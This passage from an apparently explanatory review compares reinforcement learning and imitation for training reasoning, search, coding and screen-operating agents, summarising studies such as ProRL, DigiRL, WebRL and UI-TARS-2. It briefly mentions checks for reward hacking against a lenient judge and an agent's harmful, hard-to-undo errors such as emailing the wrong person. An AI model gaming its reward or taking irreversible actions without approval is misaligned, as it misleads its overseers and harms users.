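| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in the single-attempt success rate came in the first 150 training steps, while the range of problems the model could solve hardly changed. The next 300 steps added about three points to that rate but lowered the success rate at 256 attempts by more than four. Some narrowing may therefore be avoidable. Three of the six reinforcement learning methods in the same experiment matched or slightly exceeded the starting model at 256 attempts.

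A model can guess the right answer if it has hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. The starting model had solved each of 25 school mathematics problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME contest, it solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

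"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning had helped models find solutions they could already produce. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 widened the range of problems it could solve. The fine-tuned model scored well above its starting model however many attempts each was allowed per problem. The paper suggested that reinforcement learning might also widen this range if models practised over many turns with an environment.

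Pass@k cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct solution to any problem. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Longer training

The main reply came from ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for an extended period, periodically resetting the reference copy used in the drift penalty so that the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argued that such training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model fails even after many attempts. They also thought the earlier pattern was specific to subjects such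 as mathematics, in which the starting models were already well trained.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models question by question. Four of the team had also worked on ProRL. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, including a version of the puzzle with 20 points to colour, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

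Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the ProRL developers' point about subjects, but so were 113 of the 175 losses.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average and gets 1,024 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two such tests of the same model would give different results about 47% of the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and here there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

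*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it makes the model's answers less varied. In the paper's run with a mathematics model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised the one-attempt score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

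A further experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from groups of attempts that all fail. This version gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other answers. Rejection fine-tuning cannot penalise failures, so the experiment is some evidence that doing so can matter. It covered only mathematics and models of about 7 billion parameters.

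Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that training first narrows a model's range and later widens it. In their analysis, the expected update to an option is proportional to the option's current probability, so a rare but better option hardly becomes more likely until the probabilities of the common ones have levelled off. The training run by Chen and colleagues doesn't fit this account well, because the model gained most of its newly solvable problems early and lost the ability to solve others later.

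The disagreement is partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could reuse familiar steps in puzzles with more numbers and in arrangements they had not practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, training on separate mathematical skills did not improve performance on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Agents depend heavily on combining skills because each tool call may use what an earlier one returned.

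### Questions that need two searches

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended pass@k to agents. Its measure, pass@(k, T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use tools at most T times. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent normally has to find the director's name before searching for that person. A second search within an attempt can therefore help in a way that more single-search attempts can't.

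The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. Half the questions asked for a comparison of two things named in the question, so the searches were independent. In the other half, as in the film example, one search depended on the result of another. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and the search tool returned the paragraph that best matched the agent's query. One copy of the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 200 example trajectories. Another was trained on the same 200 questions with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts and a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer.

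The team then tested each model on 100 new questions of each type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. They also tested the models on 100 mathematics problems, without a search tool, to check for side effects. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt and within 64 attempts.

| Type of question | One: start | One: SFT | One: RL | 64: start | 64: SFT | 64: RL |
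|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the pattern was the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. The model trained with reinforcement learning was slightly less reliable than the starting model on a single attempt but solved more questions within 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had given the model new abilities with a small loss of reliability, and that imitation had reduced the range of questions the model could solve.

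The evidence for new abilities is weak. Within 64 attempts, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and failed one that the starting model did solve. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶, or about 0.22, by an exact sign test.

The lead over supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the supervised model missed, and the reverse happened once. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰, or about 0.02. But this was one of several comparisons, and each method had a single training run. The reinforcement learning model's score on these questions also rose late in its run, from 78 after 850 steps, one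 more than the starting model, to 81 after 1,000. A variant with a bonus for unusual searches, which the team had to stop after 700 steps, gained four questions and lost three.

Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the attempts. The 95% intervals overlap, at 2 to 8 questions gained over the starting model and 1 to 5 lost. They do not include the variation that would come from training the model again or choosing other questions.

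The link to dependent searches is doubtful too. With only one search allowed, the starting model solved 67 of the 100 questions within 64 attempts, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 71. Most of the questions therefore didn't require two searches, and the trained model already had its four-point lead with one. Allowing more than two searches barely helped either model.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap between the trained models to the difference between practice and imitation, since both models learned from the same 200 questions. However, they built the example trajectories from HotpotQA's annotations, using a template that searched for the exact title of the first relevant article and then that of the second. A real agent doesn't know these titles in advance, so the examples may have taught the model trained on them to search using information it didn't have.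 AppWorld's own solutions caused a similar problem for supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning also involved much less training. It used one example per question and took about 12 minutes, while reinforcement learning generated about 16,000 attempts over 55 hours. The supervised model's narrow range of searches reflects its narrow examples. In 64 attempts at a question, it made 15 distinct sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Rejection fine-tuning, using varied successful attempts by the model itself, would have been a fairer test of imitation.

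Wu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset separately with supervised fine-tuning and with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per question (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's range, so the quality of the examples probably matters a great deal.

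Zhai and colleagues also examined how successful attempts changed after reinforcement learning. The starting model could predict the trained agent's searches fairly well, but its reasoning about the results less well. On the five questions gained through training, the starting model usually found the first article but then repeated its query, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name from the first result into its next search. Zhai and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to strategies the starting model already had. That is hard to distinguish from making those strategies dependable. A model that fails 64 times in a row may still have a success rate above 4%.

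### Better recovery without better single steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested longer tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, in four environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises the program. In BFCL it uses software tools, and in InterCode-SQL it writes database queries.

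In all four, the trained agents still outperformed their starting models as the number of attempts rose, up to 128. The result also held for two other reinforcement methods and on Terminal-Bench. Zhu and colleagues therefore provide broader evidence than Zhai and colleagues that reinforcement learning can increase what an agent achieves within a given number of attempts, but they did not compare it with supervised fine-tuning.

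To test whether the trained agents choose better actions throughout a task, the team collected intermediate situations, half from the starting model's attempts and half from the trained model's. They had both models propose 16 next actions in each situation and compared the average quality. On FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how much each move helped. On DeepCoder-MT, they measured quality by the share of tests that the next program passed.

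The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of those in DeepCoder-MT. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The measure of step quality may undervalue a program that fails its tests but provides useful information. This problem doesn't affect FrozenLake, where the measure was calculated exactly.

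The trained model did much better just after an error. In FrozenLake, the team inserted a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a weaker model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. After these errors, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. It also finished the task more often, at 51.3% versus 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% versus 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT.

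Zhu and colleagues call these inserted errors proxies for an agent's own mistakes, which may be harder to repair because the misunderstanding that caused them is still in the agent's context. A smaller test on BFCL used 191 of the models' own tool-call errors. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model, so the advantage isn't limited to inserted errors.

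An agent that recovers better from its errors can succeed considerably more often on long tasks, even if it makes as many errors as before, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. The trained model's advantage also appeared mainly late in an attempt, when there had been more time for something to go wrong.

To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues measured how unlikely each action on Terminal-Bench was under the starting model, using the negative logarithm of its probability (higher values mean less likely actions). The average was 12.2 for the trained model's actions and 10.3 for the starting model's own, with a large overlap. Few of the trained model's individual actions were therefore unusual for the starting model.

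Whole attempts differed much more. For each response in a successful attempt, the team divided the trained model's probability of writing it by the starting model's, then added up the natural logarithms of these ratios. The total was about 228 for the trained model's attempts and 26 for the starting model's. A total of 228 means the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the starting model to write that exact text. The gap remained large when the team compared attempts of similar length. They suggest that training makes the agent more likely to combine many plausible steps into a successful attempt.

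That is possible, but the number is weak evidence about ability. It includes all the reasoning text, so small changes in wording add up over thousands of tokens. The starting model may also have many other ways to finish the task, even if it is very unlikely to reproduce one particular attempt. The recovery tests are better evidence because they measure whether the action helped.

### When the agent has fewer turns

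An agent that relies on recovery needs enough turns to recover. Zhu and colleagues limited the number of turns and told the models how many they had left. With a quarter of the usual turns, the trained agents' advantage disappeared or reversed. The effect was largest for the 8-billion-parameter model on DeepCoder-MT, where the starting model solved 42.8% of tasks within eight attempts and the model trained with GRPO solved 31.5%. With all ten turns, the trained model solved 66.5% and the starting model 56.8%. Every DeepCoder-MT task can in principle be solved in one turn, so the limit did not make the tasks impossible.

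This is probably because ordinary outcome-based training gives the same reward for a program that passes on the first submission as for one that passes on the tenth, so the agent has little incentive to get the first one right. The team's method, BudgetMix, changes this by limiting each group of attempts to a random share of the usual number of turns, from 10% to 100%. The prompt includes the limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. The rest of the training stays the same.

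These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, as the percentage of tasks solved within eight attempts:

| Environment (full limit) | Quarter of turns: start | Standard RL | BudgetMix | All turns: start | Standard RL | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
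| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Across both model sizes and three reinforcement learning methods, BudgetMix scored on average 7.5 points higher than standard training with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points higher with half, 4.0 points higher with three quarters and about one point higher with all of them. The quality of single steps stayed level or improved slightly during training. Changing the conditions for earning the reward largely prevented weak single steps, so they are not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

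Some of the gain may come from learning to use the number in the prompt. Standard training always showed the model the full limit, so the model never practised planning for a shorter one. The tests also used limits within BudgetMix's training range. Even so, the result matters for agents that can't fix mistakes later. A coding agent can usually rerun its tests, but an agent that sends a payment or deletes a database may not be able to undo the action.

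### Dependability over long tasks

Whether training seems to add a new ability or make an existing one more dependable depends partly on the length of the task. Suppose a task has ten parts and a model gets each part right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, and has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each part to 95%, it completes the whole task 60% of the time. Someone who tested the parts separately would conclude that training had made existing skills more dependable, while someone who tested the whole task would probably see a new ability. This could explain why Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up on single answers, while Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agents stayed ahead on longer tasks.

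An agent that works alone needs to be dependable because it often gets only one attempt. It should send an email only once, for example, and many tasks have no test that could pick out a good result from several attempts. After reinforcement learning, the Nebius team's coding agent solved more of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt than its starting model solved in ten. That is a large practical gain whether the training taught the agent something new or made it more reliable at what it could already do. The rise in Composer 2's best-of-K score is also open to either interpretation.

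But other methods, such as repeated rejection fine-tuning, also train on rare successes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* notes that such methods can compete with reinforcement learning in some reasoning settings. In some of these successes, the model will have made an error and corrected it, so training on them could also teach recovery. In FireAct, imitation alone had already made a search agent much better at coping with useless results.

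Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tried repeated rejection fine-tuning. Their agents may have learned to recover because training penalised failures, or just because they practised on situations they had got into themselves. Comparing how well agents trained with reinforcement learning and with repeated rejection fine-tuning recover from the same inserted errors would help distinguish these explanations.

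## Agents that operate a screen

A screen agent reads a screenshot and responds with an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text or pressing a key combination, then receives a new screenshot. It can use almost any program made for people, but it is slower to train than a coding agent and its work is harder to check. Some studies of screen agents compare copies of one model trained with reinforcement learning to copies trained on their own successful attempts.

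### What practice on a screen requires

The internet contains vast amounts of code but very few recordings of people's clicks and keystrokes. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) treats this shortage of recordings as the main bottleneck. A single task can take dozens of steps, and a human annotator may have to perform and explain most of them. Online tutorials are only a partial substitute. According to ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), much of this material lists actions without the reasoning behind them, and models trained on it tend to copy the surface behaviour.

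Each attempt also takes a long time. ByteDance's agent needs about four seconds per step, so an attempt of 100 steps lasts nearly seven minutes, and the company ran several thousand virtual machines to collect enough attempts. University researchers have had far less computing power. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 1.74 attempts per minute on simulated Android phones using 64 processors. At that rate, 1,000 attempts take almost ten hours.

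Unlike a code repository in a container, a live website does not return to its original state after each attempt. Private copies of websites solve part of this problem, but *WEBSERV* (2025) warns that agents practising on the same server can interfere with one another and destabilise training. For example, one agent might delete a product that another is about to edit.

Most screen tasks have no equivalent of a software test suite to check the result. When Microsoft let a language model propose web tasks without strict criteria, up to 29% were impossible to complete or check. Developers therefore often use another model to judge attempts, and that model's mistakes become errors in the reward.

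### Phone tasks in 2024

Bai and colleagues started with AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to use Android phones by imitating human demonstrations. The tasks included looking up a restaurant's menu and finding a product on a shopping site. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to evaluate whether each attempt succeeded, with an average error of 2.8% against human judgments.

DigiRL uses two extra networks to choose what the agent learns from. One estimates the agent's chance of success on each task, so that training can favour successes on tasks the agent usually fails. The other estimates the chance of success after each step. A step's score combines the final result with the change in this estimate, and training keeps the step if the score exceeds 1/H, where H is the maximum number of steps. With a limit of ten steps, the threshold is 0.1, so a tap that raises the estimate from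 40% to 55% passes even without credit for the final result.

The table gives the percentage of 96 test tasks completed in each category. The "fixed" and "online" versions both used about 1,500 attempts. The starting model made all the attempts in the fixed version, while in the online version the model made about two thirds of them as it improved.

| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
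| GPT-4V with the AppAgent harness | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with numbered screen elements | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| AutoUI, imitation only (starting model) | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| CogAgent, a larger imitation-trained model | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, fixed | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, online | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| DigiRL, fixed | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL, online | 71.9 | 67.2 |

Bai and colleagues emphasise that DigiRL raised the success rate on web shopping from 17.7% to 67.2%. Online rejection fine-tuning, using the same kind of data, achieved 40 of those 50 points and a similar share of the gain on general tasks. DigiRL's remaining lead of about ten points held across two training runs, but it amounts to only nine or ten tasks in each category.

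DigiRL also doesn't penalise failures. It selects steps, then trains the model to reproduce them with the ordinary supervised objective. Its lead therefore comes from choosing better steps to imitate. In the terms used for the coding experiments, it is closer to rejection fine-tuning than to GRPO.

Part of the gap between AutoUI and the other trained agents comes from the age of the human demonstrations. Websites change their layouts and show new pop-ups, and a model trained only on old recordings may fail when they do. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on attempts from 1 to 3 June, then tracked the performance of two copies from 7 to 11 June. The frozen copy gradually got worse, while the copy that continued training did not.

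The most consistent improvement was in recovering from mistakes. In one attempt to find the In-N-Out menu, AutoUI accidentally pressed the voice-input button and stayed on that screen until it ran out of steps. DigiRL's agent failed this way less often, as theories of drift predict for a model trained on its own attempts.

### A curriculum built from failed tasks

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu et al., 2024) dealt with the shortage of tasks by generating new ones from the agent's failures. It used WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites that includes a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. The agent read each page's HTML instead of a screenshot, so the experiment tested web navigation but not the ability to read a screen.

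Training ran in phases:

1. A language model wrote variations on the tasks that the agent had failed in the previous phase.
2. A value network estimated the agent's chance of success on each new task, and the team kept those between 5% and 75%.
3. People removed any remaining tasks that were unreasonable or impossible.
4. The agent attempted the rest, and a judging model decided from the list of actions and the final page whether each attempt had succeeded.

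For instance, if the agent failed a vague request for sales figures, the next phase might include a version that specified yearly intervals. Success on the clearer task could then help it with the original.

WebRL also penalises the agent for drifting from the previous phase's version and mixes stored successes from earlier phases into the training data. It leaves out stored actions to which the agent assigns a very high or very low probability. Unlike DigiRL, WebRL can lower the probability of an action that the value network rates as worse than average.

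The table shows the percentage of 165 test tasks that each method completed. Every method listed below supervised fine-tuning started from the supervised version of the same model.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | 20.6 | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 23.0 | 24.8 | – |
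| DigiRL | 30.3 | 31.5 | – |
| WebRL | 42.4 | 43.0 | 49.1 |

With a simple prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6% and GPT-4o 13.9%.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, WebRL beat rejection fine-tuning by 19 points, or about 32 tasks, which is far more than chance would explain. However, WebRL used new tasks as well as a different algorithm. DigiRL used a fixed set of tasks, so it may have trailed WebRL by 12 points mostly because it lacked the curriculum.

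Qi and colleagues partly separated these effects by replacing WebRL's update with imitation of successes while keeping the stored attempts. The full method performed consistently better, which they attribute to the information in failed attempts. Without either the stored successes or the reinforcement update, the agent overfitted each new batch of tasks and fell below its starting score. The first comparison is more direct evidence for learning from failures than DigiRL provides, although it also changed the drift penalty.

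WebRL improved the agent even though its judging model was right only about 80% of the time. The trained agent was less likely to get stuck repeating an action than agents trained by supervised or rejection fine-tuning. For example, it learned to shorten a failed search for a pharmacy "within a 20-minute walking distance" and try again.

Later web agents have kept parts of this approach. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) based the reward only on whether the agent succeeded or failed, and found that training first by imitation was important. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also begins with imitation, on a small set of trajectories from a stronger open model, then applies GRPO in live browsers.

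In *WebGym* (2026), training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads screenshots, from 26.2% to 42.9%. The paper calls its method reinforcement learning but notes that the update is equivalent to online rejection fine-tuning. The gain therefore came from training on fresh attempts that a verifier judged successful, without penalizing failed ones.

### OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent

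In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduces the model behind it, which combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, compared with 22.0% for the best previous system and 72.4% for people. It scored 58.1% on WebArena.

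According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning taught the model to read the screen and click accurately, using data that included demonstrations by human trainers. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events, which matches the recovery that Bai and colleagues observed. Because OpenAI gave no score for the model before reinforcement learning and did not describe its practice tasks or rewards, the card is weak evidence of how much the method contributed, though it is good evidence of why OpenAI used it.

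The finished agent still had trouble recovering from mistakes in unfamiliar programs. It built a shopping list in the to-do application Todoist in all ten attempts, but completed a formatting task in an unfamiliar HTML editor in only four of ten. When it edited code in a text editor on screen, its mistakes could compound until it ran out of time. OpenAI also tested the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 harmful errors, five of which were serious or hard to undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI reduced this risk by about 90%, mainly by having the agent ask for confirmation before such actions.

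### UI-TARS-2, stage by stage

ByteDance published far more about UI-TARS-2, released in September 2025. It started with its own Seed-thinking-1.6 model, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. It first continued pretraining the model on tutorials, videos and recordings of people at work. For the recordings, annotators spoke their thoughts aloud while using their own computers, and software matched the transcripts to their actions. Some annotators were experts and others were novices working out unfamiliar tasks, so the recordings included exploration and mistakes.

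For supervised fine-tuning, ByteDance combined synthetic data with live human correction. At each step, the current model proposed an action, and a person accepted it or substituted a better one. Like DAgger, this method corrects the model in situations its own actions led to, but a person has to supervise the whole task.

ByteDance then trained the model with reinforcement learning on three groups of tasks: answering difficult research questions by browsing, carrying out general tasks on 690 websites, and playing simple browser games. Programs checked the games, and a language model compared the research answers with known ones. For the general tasks, a version of UI-TARS-2 judged each attempt from its text history and last five screenshots. ByteDance used proximal policy optimization because it gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in preliminary runs.

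After reinforcement learning, the model generated new attempts. ByteDance added the good ones to the supervised data and the weaker ones to the pretraining data, then repeated the training stages. It also trained separate versions for different kinds of task and averaged their weights to combine them, which took less compute and was more stable than training one model on all the tasks at once.

The report compares the last supervised version with the final model:

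| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (369 desktop tasks) | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web (300 web tasks) | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| AndroidWorld (116 phone tasks) | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Fifteen games (100 = human score) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

The gain on OSWorld is 4.5 percentage points, or about 17 tasks. ByteDance reports the relative increase, nearly 10.5%. Each OSWorld score has a sampling error of about 2.6 points, so this result alone would be inconclusive, but scores rose on all four tests. The practice tasks were mostly in browsers, so the improvements on desktops and phones suggest that some of what the model learned carried over.

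The agent improved most on games, perhaps because a program could check the results exactly and the agent could practise the same games repeatedly. Of the fifteen games, it surpassed the human score on one and began to make progress on another that the supervised version could not play at all, but it got worse at three.

These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised version had already been trained on successful attempts by earlier models that used reinforcement learning, so the last stage shows only part of the method's effect. But ByteDance did not give the supervised version an equal amount of further training on fresh successes, which might have closed some of the gap.

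The judge that scored the general tasks often accepted failed attempts, but ByteDance staff found no substantial reward hacking when they inspected the results. The company's explanation is that a failed attempt may still contain many correct steps, and that rewarding those helps more than rewarding the mistakes hurts. The agent's actions often became more varied during training on browsing and games, whereas training in the mathematics experiments narrowed the range of solutions.

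### OpenCUA and Fara-7B

Two other agents from 2025 learned to operate a screen by imitation alone. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 recordings of people using more than 140 applications on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. A model trained on about 27,000 plain recordings, including some the team did not release, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks.

The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning that might have led to each action. If a recording contained a mistake, the model was not trained on the wrong action, but the reasoning for the next step could describe the error and explain the correction. With this reasoning and a broader mix of data, a small model trained on about the same number of recordings reached 18.5%. Imitation can therefore teach agents to recover from mistakes when the examples include errors and corrections, as FireAct had already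 suggested for search agents.

Wang and colleagues trained their largest OpenCUA model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and added 8,000 trajectories from a system built on OpenAI's o3 to its training data. The model completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, up from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This is close to UI-TARS-2's 47.5% on the original OSWorld, but OpenCUA's data depended partly on o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

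Microsoft's Fara-7B learned from 145,000 synthetic trajectories, which cost about $1 each. To produce them, a planning agent gave instructions to a second agent that operated the browser. The planning agent also watched for loops and revised the plan when an action failed. Judging models then discarded unsuccessful attempts. Awadallah and colleagues report that the resulting model outperformed other screen agents of its size on three sets of web tasks. It also took about half as many steps as the similarly sized UI-TARS-1.5-7B on WebVoyager, a test on live websites.

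This data source worked much better for short tasks. About two thirds of Microsoft's training tasks came from agents exploring randomly chosen websites, and successful attempts at these tasks averaged five or six actions. The teacher system succeeded on 43% of tasks from its main source of such websites, but on 3% of flight searches, where successes averaged 21 actions. Length was not the only obstacle, because the system succeeded on 21% of shopping lists even though they took about 50 actions.

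The trajectories also stop before any purchase, booking or disclosure of personal data that the user has not approved. This makes the agent safer, but Awadallah and colleagues warn that it may behave unpredictably beyond those points because it has no examples of what to do there.

### Harnesses, repeated attempts and comparable scores

Changes outside the model can matter as much as its training. When Microsoft ran the same teacher system through Browserbase, a commercial browser service, the system's success rate rose from 9% to 35% on single-item shopping and from 3% to 11% on flights. WebPilot, a more elaborate harness built around GPT-4o, scored 37.2% on the full WebArena, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 13.9% on Qi and colleagues' smaller test. But the AppAgent harness barely helped GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro on phones, so a better harness is not a reliable substitute for training.

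Giving an agent access to more than the screen can bring even larger gains. UI-TARS-2 answered 7.0% of the English questions in BrowseComp, a hard research test, using only the mouse and keyboard, and 29.6% when it could also use a terminal and other tools.

Agents can also solve more tasks by attempting each one several times and keeping the best attempt. The 32-billion-parameter OpenCUA model solved 34.2% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in one attempt and 45.6% at least once in three attempts. For the largest OpenCUA model, the score rose from 45.0% to 53.2%. The three-attempt figures are upper limits for this method, since they assume a judge that always recognises a success.

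The number of steps allowed, the version of the test and the computer's date can all change a score. OpenCUA-72B scored 39.0% with 15 steps and 45.0% with 100, a bigger difference than reinforcement learning made to UI-TARS-2's score on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller model that always chose its most likely action. It solved 20.1% of tasks in one attempt but 38.6% at least once in sixteen attempts, because slight differences such as the system date led it to take different actions.

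OpenAI's agent has three different scores. The company reported 38.1% on the original OSWorld in January 2025. That May, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025), and ByteDance lists this version at 42.9%. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's agent at 31.4% on OSWorld-Verified with up to 100 steps. A gap of a few points between two companies' agents therefore shows very little about their training methods.

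In Wang and colleagues' comparison from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest OSWorld-Verified score, at 61.4%. They note that the developers of the strongest agents keep critical details of their training secret, so it is unclear whether that lead came from reinforcement learning, imitation or a better starting model.

*OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a newer class of agents, including the one in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that choose how to use the computer instead of working only through the screen. If such an agent edits a spreadsheet by writing a short program, its success is little evidence of its skill with a mouse. A fair comparison of training methods would have to give both agents the same tools.

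Comparisons within one project are more informative, and they partly agree with the coding experiments. On AppWorld, as on phones, much of the gain came from training on recent successful attempts. WebRL provides some evidence that training on failures also helps. But developers of screen agents usually have verifiers that are less reliable than test suites, which weakens both reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning.

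The scarcity of human recordings does not necessarily mean that screen agents need reinforcement learning more than coding agents do. Fara-7B shows that a developer can generate examples cheaply when an existing system can already do the task. When that system nearly always fails, as with Microsoft's flight searches, there are few successes to copy or to learn from through reinforcement learning.

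## Agents trained only by imitating stronger models

In 2026 several teams trained coding and terminal agents by imitation alone, the method used earlier for the screen agents OpenCUA and Fara-7B. The coding and terminal agents are easier to compare with reinforcement-trained ones because many of both kinds have been evaluated on the same tests.

### Imitation without tests

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on a stronger model's trajectories without running tests to check them. The stronger model, or teacher, first receives a working codebase, a randomly chosen function and a vague claim that the function has a certain type of bug. Usually there is no such bug, so the teacher may add a missing check, tidy the code or correct the documentation. It then rewrites its change as a request in the style of a GitHub issue. In a fresh attempt, it sees only the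 request and the original code, and tries to make the same change.

A program then compares the two patches line by line:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

P₁ and P₂ are the sets of changed lines in the first and second patches. If the first patch changes eight lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.75. The developer can keep only the trajectories whose r is above a chosen threshold.

Tim Dettmers, one of SERA's developers, writes on his personal website that the team had 32 GPUs and, for much of the project, one person working on it nearly alone, so it could not build the software to run tests for every codebase. The vague instructions came about because the teacher, when asked to fix bugs, often restructured the code instead. This annoyed the team, but they decided to use these changes rather than prevent them.

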